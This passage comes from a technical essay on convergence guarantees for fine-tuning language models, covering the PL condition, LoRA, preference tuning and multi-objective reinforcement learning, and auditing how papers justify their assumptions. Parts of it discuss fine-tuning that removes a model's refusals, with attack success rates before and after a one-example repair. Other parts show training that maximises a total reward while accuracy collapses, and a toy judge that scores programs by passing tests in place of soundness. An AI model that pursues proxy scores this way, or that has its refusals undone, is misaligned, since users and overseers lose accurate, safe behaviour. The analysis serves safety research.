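Suppose training settles at a point with no direction of downward curvature, and the factors there do not use their full rank, so they have a spare column. If a rank-one change to δ could lower the loss, placing it in that column would reveal a direction of downward curvature, so no such change exists. Because the loss is convex in δ, the point is a global minimum. The proof handles the remaining points, where the factors use their full rank, by counting. At such a point, a symmetric matrix built from the slopes of the loss with respect to the KN outputs must send r independent directions to zero. This imposes r(r + 1)/2 conditions on only KN free numbers. When the conditions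 outnumber the free numbers, a random perturbation rules out such points with probability one.

The proof depends on the perturbation, which developers do not use. Jang and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply without it, and read their result as showing that LoRA "generically" has no spurious local minima. Adding a small perturbation would raise the loss only slightly. If its size is at most ε, the solution's loss exceeds the minimum by at most 2ε times the nuclear norm of the best δ (the sum of that matrix's singular values).

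Applying the landscape result to a training run also requires the result that gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a saddle. LoRA sets one factor to exactly zero, so its start is not random in the sense this second result requires. This may not matter in practice. In the two-weight network, gradient flow from any start with b = 0 and a ≠ 0 reaches zero loss, because a² − b² stays positive and would have to be zero at the saddle at the origin. The analysis also gives no rate, so it doesn't limit how long a run may stay near a saddle.

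The meaning of K decides whether the rank condition is realistic. Jang and colleagues define it as the output dimension of the network: one for a yes-or-no classifier, k for a classifier with k classes, and the length of the target vector for squared loss. They also give the logits of tokens as an example of an output. For 1,000 examples this gives very different requirements:

| Task | K | KN | Smallest sufficient rank |
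|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classification | 1 | 1,000 | 45 |
| Predicting one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 | 128,000 | 1.28 × 10⁸ | 16,000 |
| Predicting 500 tokens per example | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | about 358,000 |

A rank of 45 is feasible, but 16,000 is more than the maximum rank of a typical weight matrix in a model with 8 billion parameters, which is about 4,096 wide. At rank 16,000, LoRA would train several times as many numbers as the matrix contains. Counting only the log-probability of the correct token as the output, which made the kernel argument look better earlier, does not help here because the theorem requires a loss that is convex and never negative as a function of the output. With that output, the loss is minus the log-probability, which can fall without limit in the linear approximation.

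Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a linearised RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, on six classification tasks, each with 32 examples and two labels. KN is 64 for these tasks, so a rank of 11 is enough. They also tested linearised models on an image task with 48 examples and three labels, and a speech task with 64 examples and four labels. In every task, training at different ranks reached the same loss as full fine-tuning, as the theorem predicts. Lower ranks took longer, and they suggest that plateaus or saddles are the cause. Because the networks were linearised, the experiments test the landscape result but not the approximation it depends on.

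The paper also bounds how much worse the solution does on new data from the same distribution. For cross-entropy with K = 2, N = 32 and 95% confidence, the bound is at least 7.4 times R‖δ‖, where R limits the size of the output gradients and ‖δ‖ is the nuclear norm of the best possible change. Moving any output by 1 requires R‖δ‖ to be at least 1, and guessing between two labels gives a loss of only 0.69, so the bound is uninformative with 32 examples. With R‖δ‖ = 1, reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 180,000 examples. The rank condition would then require a rank of almost 850, so adding examples to tighten the bound makes the rank condition harder to meet.

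### LoRA outside the kernel regime

A later analysis drops the linear approximation. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, study the actual training loss with weight decay, which for SGD is equivalent to adding a penalty λ times the nuclear norm of the update X = ABᵀ. (AdamW applies weight decay differently, so this equivalence does not carry over to it exactly.) In place of linearity they make three assumptions:

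- Full fine-tuning with this penalty has a global minimiser X* of low rank r*, and LoRA's rank r is at least r*.
- For every X of rank at most r within a distance D of X*, the loss curves upwards towards X* on average. Exactly, ⟨∇L(X) − ∇L(X*), X − X*⟩ ≥ α‖X − X*‖², with α above zero.
- In the same region, the curvature along certain low-rank directions is at most β.

The assumptions are weaker than requiring convexity and smoothness for all changes to the weights, but the second is still strong. For instance, it rules out another stationary point of the unpenalised loss in the region with the same gradient as X*.

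The theorem concerns points in the region where LoRA's gradient is zero and nothing curves downwards. If 2α is greater than β, every such point is a global minimum. Kim and colleagues expect practical problems to be less well conditioned than that. In those, a point of this kind may be spurious, but only if the update uses all r of its available dimensions substantially. Write s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … for the singular values of the update, which measure its strength in each dimension. A spurious solution must have

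sᵣ ≥ (2α/β) sᵣ*

and it must lie some distance from X*. The title of the paper describes such a run as one that "fails loudly".

Developers can check for a spurious solution without knowing the minimum loss L*. The stuck run in the measurement section looked healthy when its final loss was used in place of that unknown minimum. With LoRA, a developer can compute the singular values of every update after training, which takes little computation. If the smallest singular value of every update is below the threshold, and the theorem's assumptions hold, the run has not settled at a spurious solution. If any update fails this check, the developer can discard the run or start again with a smaller initialisation.

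How conspicuous a failure must be depends on α and β. Kim and colleagues estimated both from 1,000 random samples within a distance of 5, with λ = 0.01, and report the values for the weight matrix with the worst ratio. The last two columns below give the lower bounds that their theorem implies for a spurious solution, in units of its own third singular value. These bounds assume that r* is 3, the rank Kim and colleagues found for the minimiser on a sentiment task with this λ.

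| LoRA rank | α | β/α | Smallest singular value | Distance from X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0061 | 8.0 | 0.25 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 0.0029 | 18.7 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 320.8 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| 64 | −0.0445 | not defined | no guarantee | no guarantee |

At rank 8 a failed run is easy to recognise. At rank 32 the theorem allows spurious solutions whose extra dimensions are almost unused and which lie very close to the global minimiser, so a failed run could be hard to recognise. At rank 64 α is negative, and Kim and colleagues say their theory no longer applies. Random sampling can also miss the worst points, so the true α may be lower than estimated and the true β higher. This calls for caution even at rank 8, where α is already small.

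Whether the low-rank assumption holds depends on the strength of the weight decay, λ. Without weight decay, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base on the sentiment task gave updates of rank up to 749, close to the maximum of 768. The rank was 107 with λ = 0.001, 5 with λ = 0.005, and 1 with λ = 0.1. A developer who uses little or no weight decay therefore cannot assume that r* is small. Kim and colleagues extend the theorem to approximately low-rank minimisers, but the conclusion is then also approximate.

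Their argument that training "probably won't fail" is less rigorous than the theorem. They reason that LoRA starts from a zero update, which is near the global minimiser if fine-tuning needs only a small change, while spurious solutions are supposed to be far away. The penalty guarantees that the nuclear norm of X* is at most the starting loss divided by λ, but with a starting loss of 0.69 and λ = 0.01 that bound is 69, much too loose to show that X* lies within the distance of 5 where they estimated the constants.

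They also prove that SGD with weight decay pushes an update towards low rank, but the bound is weak at ordinary settings. With a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 0.001, λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 10%, the upper bound on the rank is about 12 million, although the rank of these matrices cannot exceed 768.

The experiments give better support. On the sentiment task with rank 8, runs from the usual zero start reached a solution with low rank, small norm and good test accuracy. A run from a large random start got stuck at a high training loss, with an update of high rank and large norm, and did poorly on test data. Smaller random starts did not lead to a spurious solution. The failure was easy to detect from the training loss, but it was the only one the researchers managed to provoke, and the model was far smaller than current ones.

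The check detects only failures of optimisation. An update can be small, low-rank and globally optimal and still leave the model with unintended behaviour, as when safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply.

### Preference tuning inside a ball

Developers also fine-tune models on preferences, using pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one. SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment) is a method of this kind that draws the pairs from the model as it trains. For each pair, let the margin be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the other. SAIL maximises the average of log σ(τ × margin), where σ is the sigmoid function and τ is a scaling constant. (The original papers write β for τ.)

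*On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a PL inequality for this objective, with the sign changed because training maximises it. The proof assumes a log-linear policy, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features minus a normalising term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. The feature vectors have length at most 1, and training adjusts only the weights θ. The proof also assumes a positive lower bound on the Fisher information matrix, which means that moving the weights in any direction changes the model's probabilities by at least a certain amount.

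Under these assumptions the unmodified objective is strongly concave, and therefore PL, in a ball around the starting weights with radius below 0.174/τ. This guarantee covers only models that have barely begun to learn the preferences. Inside the ball the margin is at most twice the radius, so the probability that the objective assigns to the preferred response being better can rise from 50% to at most σ(0.348), or about 59%.

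To enlarge the region, Wu and colleagues subtract a penalty of γ times the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. They call the result SAIL-RevKL. Its curvature adds to the PL constant in a ball of radius R, for which they prove

μ ≥ [γ/2 + 2 log(2 + e²ˣ + e⁻²ˣ) − 2e²ˣ] λ, with x = τR

Here λ is a positive number that comes from the Fisher assumption. For any R, a large enough γ makes the bracket positive. But in the experiments that fit the theory best, the largest γ was 0.1, which widens the guaranteed radius only from 0.174/τ to about 0.184/τ. Covering a ball in which the preference probability can reach 90% requires a γ of at least 26. A penalty that heavy would keep the model close to the reference and could defeat much of the purpose of training. These are worst-case bounds, so the real objective may be well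 behaved over a larger region than the proof covers.

The optimum in the theorem is the best point inside the ball, and the algorithm projects the weights back whenever a step takes them outside. The PL inequality therefore compares the model's loss with the best loss in a region that the developer chose. A smaller ball makes the inequality easier to prove, but the optimum is then the best of a narrower set of models.

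Smoothness follows from the log-linear form, but Wu and colleagues explain that the constant they can derive is too large to give a meaningful rate, so they assume a sufficiently small one instead. Their stated rate for the objective also needs unusually good conditioning, because the guaranteed gap shrinks with each step only if the smoothness constant is less than about 1.62 times μ. An appendix theorem bounds the distance to the optimum without this limit, but its rate is slow. With a smoothness constant of 100 and μ = 0.1, it guarantees a thousandfold reduction in the squared distance after about 6.9 million steps, while the basic PL theorem guarantees the same reduction in the gap after about 6,900.

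Even training only the last layer of a language model fits the assumptions imperfectly. The last layer is log-linear for a one-token reply, but in longer replies each token has its own normalising term, which depends on the weights and the preceding words. The Fisher assumption also fails for an ordinary output layer, because adding the same vector to every token's weights leaves all probabilities unchanged. This is probably harmless, since the gradient has no component in those directions. Rare tokens are a more serious problem. If a token's probability never exceeds one in a million, the Fisher matrix has an eigenvalue of at most about that size, and the guaranteed μ shrinks with it.

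Most of the paper's language-model experiments use LoRA, which the theory does not cover, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. On a safety dataset, GPT-4 preferred a half-billion-parameter model's responses to the dataset's preferred responses 43% of the time with SAIL-RevKL and 29% with plain SAIL. When they trained only the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on a general dataset rose from 5% to 13%. With LoRA on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3, the win rate rose from 15% to 30%, but the average score relative to the reference responses got worse. These results suggest that the penalty is useful, but win rates do not show whether the PL inequality held or how close training came to the optimum.

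### A PL constant that depends on the best response

Reinforcement learning maximises a score that the model's responses earn, and developers often build that score from several rewards, for example for accuracy, clarity and brevity. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a PL constant for the expected score V on a single prompt. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the best response, s* the score of that response and B a bound on the size of any score. The constant is

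μ = (1/2B) [ (p/(1 − p)) s*γ − 2BS ]

where S is the largest singular value of the matrix that relates the weights to the logits, and γ (unrelated to the penalty above) measures the gradient signal from the best response. The first term in the bracket is the pull towards the best response and the second is the most that all other responses could pull against it. The constant is positive only if

p/(1 − p) > 2BS/(s*γ)

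If s* = B and γ = 0.1S, then p must exceed 95%, so the theorem applies to learning the best response only if the model already gives it almost every time.

The paper's other assumptions make matters worse. One requires every token probability to stay below 1 − ε unless the policy is already optimal. For a 100-token response with ε = 0.01, p can then be at most 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even with perfectly aligned token gradients and ideal conditioning, γ is 0.1S and μ is about −0.97S.

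Other choices of ε do not help. For a response of T tokens, p/(1 − p) is at most 1/(εT), and γ is at most about ε√T S. Their product is at most S/√T, so the positive term is at most BS/√T, which is less than 2BS. Under the stated assumptions, μ is therefore negative for every policy that is not yet optimal, and the inequality holds trivially because a squared gradient is never negative.

Another problem is that the proof bounds the length of the gradient by μ times the optimality gap, whereas the PL condition bounds the squared length. With a fixed positive μ, the unsquared version would still lead to the optimum, but the gap would shrink in inverse proportion to the number of steps instead of at a linear rate.

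The dependence on p is real all the same, and a model with one parameter shows it. Suppose there are two responses with scores 1 and 0, and the model gives the better one with probability p = σ(w). Then V = p, the gap is 1 − p and the slope is p(1 − p), so the PL ratio is

½p²(1 − p)

This ratio is 0.06 at p = 0.5 but 0.0000005 at p = 0.001. Gradient flow takes time roughly 1/p to raise a response from a small probability p to even odds. The ratio also goes to zero as p approaches 1, for the same reason as with cross-entropy. A PL constant for reinforcement learning can therefore hold only over a limited range of probabilities, and it is tiny when the desired behaviour is rare at the start.

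### When the total rises and one objective falls

Lu and Jiang warn that a favourable μ would guarantee progress only in the total score, because V can rise while one of its components falls. They derive a rule for when this happens. If a small update multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηs), where s is its total score, and then rescales the probabilities, the average of any one reward changes, to first order, by η times the covariance between that reward and the total score. For example, the update lowers accuracy if responses with high total scores tend to have low accuracy.

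In an invented example, a model can give two responses to a mathematics question, and training maximizes the expected sum of their scores for accuracy, clarity and brevity. The correct response is long and muddled, and scores 1, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 1.5. The wrong response is clear and short, and scores 0, 0.9 and 1.0, for a total of 1.9. Training moves all the probability to the wrong response, so the expected total converges to its global maximum while accuracy falls to zero. By the standard of a convergence theorem, this run is a complete success. Raising the weight on accuracy from 1 to 1.5 would reverse the outcome, so the result depends on the weights the developer chose before training.

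In the experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model of Qwen2.5 ended with an accuracy of 0.535 on a set of mathematics problems when it was trained for accuracy alone. When it was trained on a weighted sum of accuracy, clarity and brevity, its accuracy reached about 0.50 and then fell to 0.359 by the end of the run. On a summarisation task, another run raised faithfulness, but the share of the source's content that the summaries covered fell from 0.241 to 0.054. The summaries had shrunk from 44 tokens to about four, which left little room for unfaithful statements or for the source's content.

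The effect varied between models. It appeared in 19 of 30 runs on the mathematics problems, and 18 of those 19 used one of two Qwen2.5 models. Under the same procedure, most methods improved all three objectives on Qwen3-1.7B. Lu and Jiang suggest that a small PL constant μ may explain the difference, but their experiments test the covariance rule and a reweighting method based on it, not μ. The rule did not predict every decline. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from its peak even though its covariance with the total was almost never negative. They attribute this to the rule describing only one small step.

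The reweighting method raises the weight of an objective when its covariance drops below a target. On the mathematics problems, it raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 but made answers somewhat longer. It did not prevent or reverse the collapse in summarisation. For a developer with a safety reward among several others, the easier precaution is to log each reward separately, since a fall in any one of them can go unnoticed in the total.

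Another approach treats safety as a constraint instead of one term in a sum. The developer maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm, and a multiplier on the harm term rises whenever the model exceeds the limit. This is a primal-dual method, which aims for a point where the model and the multiplier balance. Such methods can circle that point, so many guarantees apply to an average over the whole run. Averaging a neural network's weights is not the same as averaging its behaviour, and the developer deploys the final model, so a guarantee for the last iterate is more useful.

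*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment* addresses this problem and treats exact policies separately from parameterised ones. An exact policy can assign any probabilities to the possible responses. Expected helpfulness and expected harm are linear in those probabilities, and a KL penalty is convex, so the problem is convex and needs no PL condition. A language model is a parameterised policy. Training adjusts its weights, and the probabilities depend on the weights in a complicated way, so the problem is no longer convex. Changing the answer to one prompt also changes the answers to others. A theorem for exact policies therefore describes an idealised training process that the network may be unable to follow. The covariance rule has the same limitation because it starts from an update to the probabilities. Readers of a convergence guarantee for safe alignment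 should check which of these two settings it covers.

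## How often papers assume the conditions instead of checking them

Many of the theorems discussed so far assume the PL condition or smoothness, and it is hard to say how often papers do so without checking. An arXiv search for surveys of how often deep learning optimization papers assume either condition without verifying it empirically found no published count, though one may exist elsewhere. Karimi and colleagues note that their 2016 paper has several thousand citations, but they do not sort the citing papers by how each supports the condition.

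### A sample of ten papers

Five more arXiv searches, limited to 2025 and 2026, give a small sample of papers on fine-tuning and optimisers that invoke PL. The queries were:

- "fine-tuning large language models convergence under PL condition"
- "optimizer convergence rate Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition large language model training experiments"
- "'PL condition' LoRA fine-tuning linear convergence assumption over-parameterized Liu Zhu Belkin"
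- "zeroth-order fine-tuning of large language models convergence under PL inequality effective rank"
- "we empirically verify the PL condition holds during LLM fine-tuning by measuring gradient norm squared over loss gap"

Eight of the ten papers came from these searches. The other two, *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) and *RODE* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), came from earlier leads.

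| Support for the PL condition | Papers |
|---|---|
| Derived from other assumptions | 2 |
| Measured on a training run | 0 |
| Supported only by a citation | 2 |
| Simply assumed | 6 |

The sorting is based on three papers that were opened, the two just named and *SDS-LoRA*, and on only the passages about PL in the other seven, which may support the assumption elsewhere. The searches were also biased, so these ten papers can't be used to estimate a rate for the field. The searches returned only papers that mention PL, which excludes papers that rely on smoothness alone, and the third query favoured papers that cite the wide-network theorem. The sample also leaves out at least one paper that belongs in the first row, Lu and Jiang's work on multi-objective alignment. Aich and colleagues did measure the PL ratio, but on image classifiers.

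The two derived constants come from Wu and colleagues, whose proof the previous section covered, and from *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), which derives a constant for cross-entropy that changes with the logits. If u is the list of logits for a vocabulary of V tokens, the inequality with L* = 0 holds at u with

μ(u) = (V − 1)/(2V²) × exp(−√2‖u‖)

If V is 128,000 and every logit equals 1, then ‖u‖ is about 358 and the formula gives a constant below 10⁻²²⁵. The true PL ratio at that point, taken with respect to the logits, is about 0.04. The proven constant is useless here, but readers can find that out by evaluating the formula, which they can't do when a paper only assumes μ.

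*PRISM* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning batches, is among the papers that simply assume PL. It requires PL at every parameter setting, although PL cannot hold globally for standard neural networks. In its theorem, μ affects the guarantee on the final loss as well as the speed, because the bound on the gap includes a term that approaches 5δ²/(4μ), where δ² limits the error from selecting batches. With δ² = 0.01, that term approaches 0.125 for μ = 0.1 but 125 for μ = 0.0001, which is too high to be useful.

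*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) also assumes a global condition, but notes in a remark that without it the loss still falls at every step and the smallest gradient still shrinks towards zero. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), on language models that improve themselves, assumes PL only locally. Its theorem shows that the model's most likely answer to each question stays the same throughout training, and the paper states that this no longer follows from the initial margin alone if PL fails. Even with PL, wrong answers are preserved too, so the bound on the error rate starts from the share of questions the model already got wrong.

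*Train Less, Infer Faster* assumes PL for the original loss and proves that its own way of changing the weights preserves it. *RODE* introduces a new optimiser and analyses a simplified version of it, assuming PL and a minimum alignment between each step and the gradient. It cites the 2016 paper by Karimi and colleagues for PL. That paper explains the condition and its consequences, but gives no reason to think that it holds for the loss of the nine-billion-parameter model fine-tuned in *RODE*.

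### How a citation stretches a theorem

*Gluon* (2025), a study of Muon and related optimisers, supports the PL condition with a single reference. It calls the condition especially relevant to heavily over-parameterised networks because PL "has been shown to capture the properties of their loss landscapes". Shulgin's thesis repeats the passage and identifies the reference as a 2022 paper by Liu and others, apparently the published version of the wide-network theorem.

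That theorem covers squared loss in a ball around a random starting point, for networks whose width grows at least in proportion to the number of training targets. In the earlier example of 500,000 training tokens, a model about 4,096 wide would be over a hundred times too narrow, even if each token counts as one target and we ignore the theorem's other factors, which increase the required width. The condition in *Gluon* has to hold at every parameter setting, for a network of any width.

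Shulgin measured the smoothness constants along training runs but relied on a citation for the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. He found that L₀, the part of the curvature bound that does not grow with the gradient, was close to zero in every layer. In that case, the number of steps within which *Gluon* guarantees a given gap above the minimum loss is proportional to 1/√μ, where μ is the PL constant. If μ were a million times smaller, the guarantee would require a thousand times as many steps.

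Older papers use similar wording. *High Probability Convergence Bounds for Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent with Sub-Weibull Noise* (2020) calls PL considerably more applicable to neural networks than strong convexity. Its examples are deep linear networks, in large regions of parameter space, and two-layer networks with an extra identity mapping. *Formal guarantees for heuristic optimization algorithms used in machine learning* (2022) describes PL as "formally proved to hold locally in deep neural networks". The phrase omits the network width such a proof needs.

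Oh and colleagues are more careful. They grant that PL can be restrictive in deep learning generally, but call it plausible when fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model, because the loss landscape there is "typically better conditioned". They cite one paper for this. Even if the claim is right, it only compares fine-tuning with ordinary training, so a developer can't use it to work out whether μ is 1 or 10⁻⁷.

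Citations have also overstated the support for the low-rank assumption behind MeZO. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) adopts a weaker version and defends it by saying that the original was "already validated in prior work". The validation it describes consists of MeZO's fast convergence in practice and studies that found low-rank curvature in deep networks. But as noted earlier, fast convergence does not reveal the effective rank.

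### An audit of one safety paper

*Safety at One Shot* builds on the same low-rank assumption. Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals, sometimes even when the new training data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues repair a damaged model by fine-tuning it again for ten epochs on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks answered with a short refusal. To explain why this works so quickly, they offer a theorem they call "dimension-free global convergence".

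In the theorem, ℓ bounds the curvature near each iterate and r bounds its effective rank. If the step size η is at most 1/(ℓr), each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap L(θ) − L* by at most 1 − μη. The number of steps needed is then of order rℓ/μ times a logarithm, regardless of the number of parameters.

The theorem's statement lists only the effective-rank assumption, but the proof in the appendix also uses the PL condition, which the paper introduces as a further assumption just before the theorem. The PL constant μ appears in the theorem's conclusion, but someone who quotes the theorem alone may not realize that it depends on the PL condition.

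PL also accounts for nearly all of this theorem's result. The basic PL proof for gradient descent already gives a rate that does not contain the number of parameters, and it has ℓ where this theorem has rℓ. Using the effective rank therefore makes the guarantee r times slower. MeZO needs the effective-rank assumption because it steps in random directions, but a step along the exact gradient needs only the bound ℓ. With ℓ = 100, μ = 0.1 and r = 20, the guarantee for a thousandfold reduction rises from 6,900 steps to about 138,000. In both versions, the rate is independent of model size only if the constants don't change with size.

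The theorem also doesn't explain recovery within ten epochs. Ten epochs on one example are only ten steps. Since μ cannot exceed ℓ and η is at most 1/(ℓr), the theorem guarantees that each step removes at most 1/r of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that about 20 directions were enough to restore refusals. If r were also 20, the theorem could guarantee at most a 40% reduction in the gap after ten steps.

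The paper defines L* in a single line as both the infimum of the loss and "the loss at convergence". These are equal only if training reaches the lowest possible loss, which is what the theorem is meant to establish. If L* is the infimum, PL is a strong premise that rules out stuck runs. If L* is the loss at convergence, the theorem shows only that the loss approaches its final value, and the stuck run in the measurement section would satisfy the PL condition with μ = 0.50. With cross-entropy on a single example, no finite weights reach the infimum, so the two definitions never agree exactly.

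The paper and its appendix give no estimate of μ or ℓ. The paper assumes that the curvature has low rank, but its evidence is about the gradient. Zhang and colleagues decompose the gradients of safety examples in each weight matrix and find that the 20 largest singular values account for 86% to 95% of the squared size in four models. But each token in a text adds only a rank-one matrix to the gradient, so a short text produces a low-rank gradient whatever the curvature is.

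Even if every constant were known, the theorem would bound only the loss on the repair example. Safety depends on the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, which can differ between repairs that the theorem does not distinguish. Zhang and colleagues repaired the same damaged Llama 2 model with different single examples. The attack success rate fell from 95.2% to zero with a general refusal, but only to 12.4% with a refusal about hate and violence and to 16.4% with one about malware.

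The experiments are much stronger evidence than the theorem. The main ones measured attack success on 330 harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples and again after the repair:

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

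Mistral still answers about one harmful request in six after the repair, though fewer than it did originally. Zero successes in 330 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9% on similar requests, at 95% confidence. The results were nearly the same when the harmful dataset had 1,000 examples. The repair hardly affected ordinary abilities. When the models had been fine-tuned on school mathematics, it left Llama's accuracy at 84.9% and lowered Mistral's from 51.5% to 51.2%. Zhang and colleagues also tested several kinds of poisoned data, but they leave principled defences against adaptive attackers to future work. All these results come from experiments, so a developer could cite them without relying on the theorem.

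### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper. For theoretical results, authors report whether the paper gives the full set of assumptions and a complete proof. The checklist guidelines say that each theorem should state or reference all its assumptions. Under limitations, they ask authors to point out strong assumptions, say how robust the results are when these fail, and consider how the assumptions might be violated in practice and what would follow.

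The theorem in *Safety at One Shot* falls short of that standard because its statement leaves out PL. *SDS-LoRA* includes PL in its theorem and notes that the condition can be restrictive. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* and *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* discuss what still holds without PL, which is the kind of reflection the guidelines call for.

However, the checklist does not require authors to test an assumption or estimate its constants, so a paper can satisfy it with a μ that nobody has estimated. In *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024), Tran and colleagues urge researchers to verify new assumptions by measuring the quantities that appear in the proofs.

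### A condition that can be checked

Kawaguchi and Sun (2021) based the theorem in *A Recipe for Global Convergence Guarantee in Deep Neural Networks* on a condition they could test. Their "expressivity condition" concerns the matrix formed by the last hidden layer's outputs on all n training inputs, plus a column of ones. This matrix must have rank n for at least one setting of the hidden weights. With those weights, a suitable last layer could produce any outputs on the training set.

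One random setting of the weights is enough to test whether the rank is n. The rank is n exactly when a certain determinant is nonzero, and for networks built from real-analytic (very smooth) functions, a determinant that is nonzero at one setting is nonzero at almost all of them. PL is harder to test because it has to hold with the same μ at every point the run visits.

The method first trains the network normally, for 60% of the epochs in the main experiments. It then adds a little noise to the hidden weights and trains only the last layer, which is a convex problem. The theorem guarantees that the gap to the global minimum then falls in inverse proportion to the number of further steps. Kawaguchi and Sun confirmed that the condition held for a modified ResNet-18 on five image datasets. The method did not harm performance. On CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, its test error was 6.84%, against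 7.01% for ordinary training.

Meeting the condition required replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation and adding a layer with 1.1 neurons for each training example, or 55,000 neurons for CIFAR-10. At the same ratio, the fine-tuning set of 500,000 tokens would need 550,000 neurons, and connecting them to a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would take about 70 billion weights.

The check also doesn't cover the squared distance to the best last layer, which is part of the bound. With cross-entropy, no finite last layer is best if the network can fit every label. The experiments used cross-entropy with a small weight decay, which makes the best last layer finite but changes the loss slightly.

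### The case for assuming the condition anyway

An unchecked assumption can still be a reasonable idealisation for explaining or designing an algorithm. Karimi and colleagues write that local versions of PL may help explain why gradient methods train neural networks successfully. *Formal guarantees for heuristic optimization algorithms used in machine learning* defends PL by pointing out that the proofs need it only along the path the run takes. Shulgin argues for a layer-by-layer smoothness condition partly because it gives a suitable learning rate for each group of parameters, and a developer can try those rates.

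*SDS-LoRA* uses the PL assumption to compare two methods without knowing the PL constant μ. Under PL, Oh and colleagues prove that each step of ordinary LoRA removes at least a fraction μα/(2βκ⁴) of the remaining gap. Here α measures how much of the gradient the current low-rank directions capture, and κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of the LoRA factors. For their own method, the fraction is μα/(2β). With κ = 10, the guaranteed progress per step is 10,000 times as large for any value of μ, because μ cancels in the comparison.

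Comparing the two guarantees gave a reason to try the new method, and the experiments supported it. With the language model Gemma-2B at rank 8, the new method averaged 73.3% accuracy on eight reasoning tests, against 64.9% for ordinary LoRA. But the comparison doesn't prove that either method is faster in practice, and the theorem covers gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW.

PL is a much weaker basis for argument when the aim is assurance about a particular run. Karimi and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which argues that PL is both necessary and sufficient for gradient descent to converge linearly. Assuming PL for a run therefore means assuming nearly everything the theorem concludes about it. If a false assumption leads to a bad algorithm, benchmark results will usually reveal it, but a developer who cites the theorem instead of taking measurements has no such check. The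 guaranteed number of steps also depends on the value of μ, which no longer cancels.

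## Why a minimised training loss can belong to an unintended model

Suppose the PL condition holds with a constant the developer has measured, and training has brought the loss to its minimum. The developer then knows how the model scores on the training data, but not which of the possible minima training reached, whether the intended behaviour gets the best score, or how the model behaves on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data.

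### Many models with the same loss

Take a model that has to judge whether a program is correct. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the program's logic is sound and x₂ is 1 if the program passes a short list of tests. The developers want the model to rely on x₁. In the training data the two features always agree, so every sound program has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a target of 1, and the loss is

L = ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

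Half the squared gradient is 2L, so the PL condition holds everywhere with μ = 2. The smoothness constant is also 2, and gradient descent with a step size of ½ reaches zero loss in one step, so no convergence guarantee could be better. But the loss always has the same slope in both weights, so w₁ − w₂ never changes. A run from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), and a run from (−0.2, 0.8) ends at (0, 1), where the model's score depends only on the tests. As in the two-weight network, the starting point determines which minimum the run reaches. Here the difference matters because the second model gives full marks to an unsound program that passes the tests.

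Real image classifiers have minima of this kind too. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas constructed starting weights from which ordinary SGD fits every training image but does much worse on new ones. Constructing these weights doesn't require the true labels, because it is enough to train the network on the training images with random labels first. With explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, SGD generalised well even from these starting weights. They also point out that runs from independent random starts tend to generalise about equally well, so SGD seems to avoid bad minima in ordinary training. That is less reassuring for fine-tuning, which starts from weights already trained on other data and objectives.

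D'Amour and colleagues named the general problem underspecification in 2020. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained sets of models that differed only in random seed. Models in the same set scored nearly the same on ordinary tests but diverged on stress tests, such as medical images from a camera type absent from the training data. A developer therefore can't tell from a good score on held-out data which of the possible models they have.

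Newer work tries to explain what selects the minimum. One candidate is simplicity. In singular learning theory, which studies models whose minima are not isolated points, a Bayesian learner that has seen n examples gives each solution a weight of roughly

e^(−nL) n^(−λ)

where λ, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. At an ordinary minimum, each direction that has to be set precisely adds ½ to λ. If two solutions have the same loss and their coefficients differ by 1, then after 1,000 examples the simpler solution has 1,000 times the weight. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) applies this theory to reinforcement learning. It predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret (the reward lost relative to the best policy) to complex policies with low regret. In a small gridworld, regret did fall in sharp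 steps while the estimated complexity rose.

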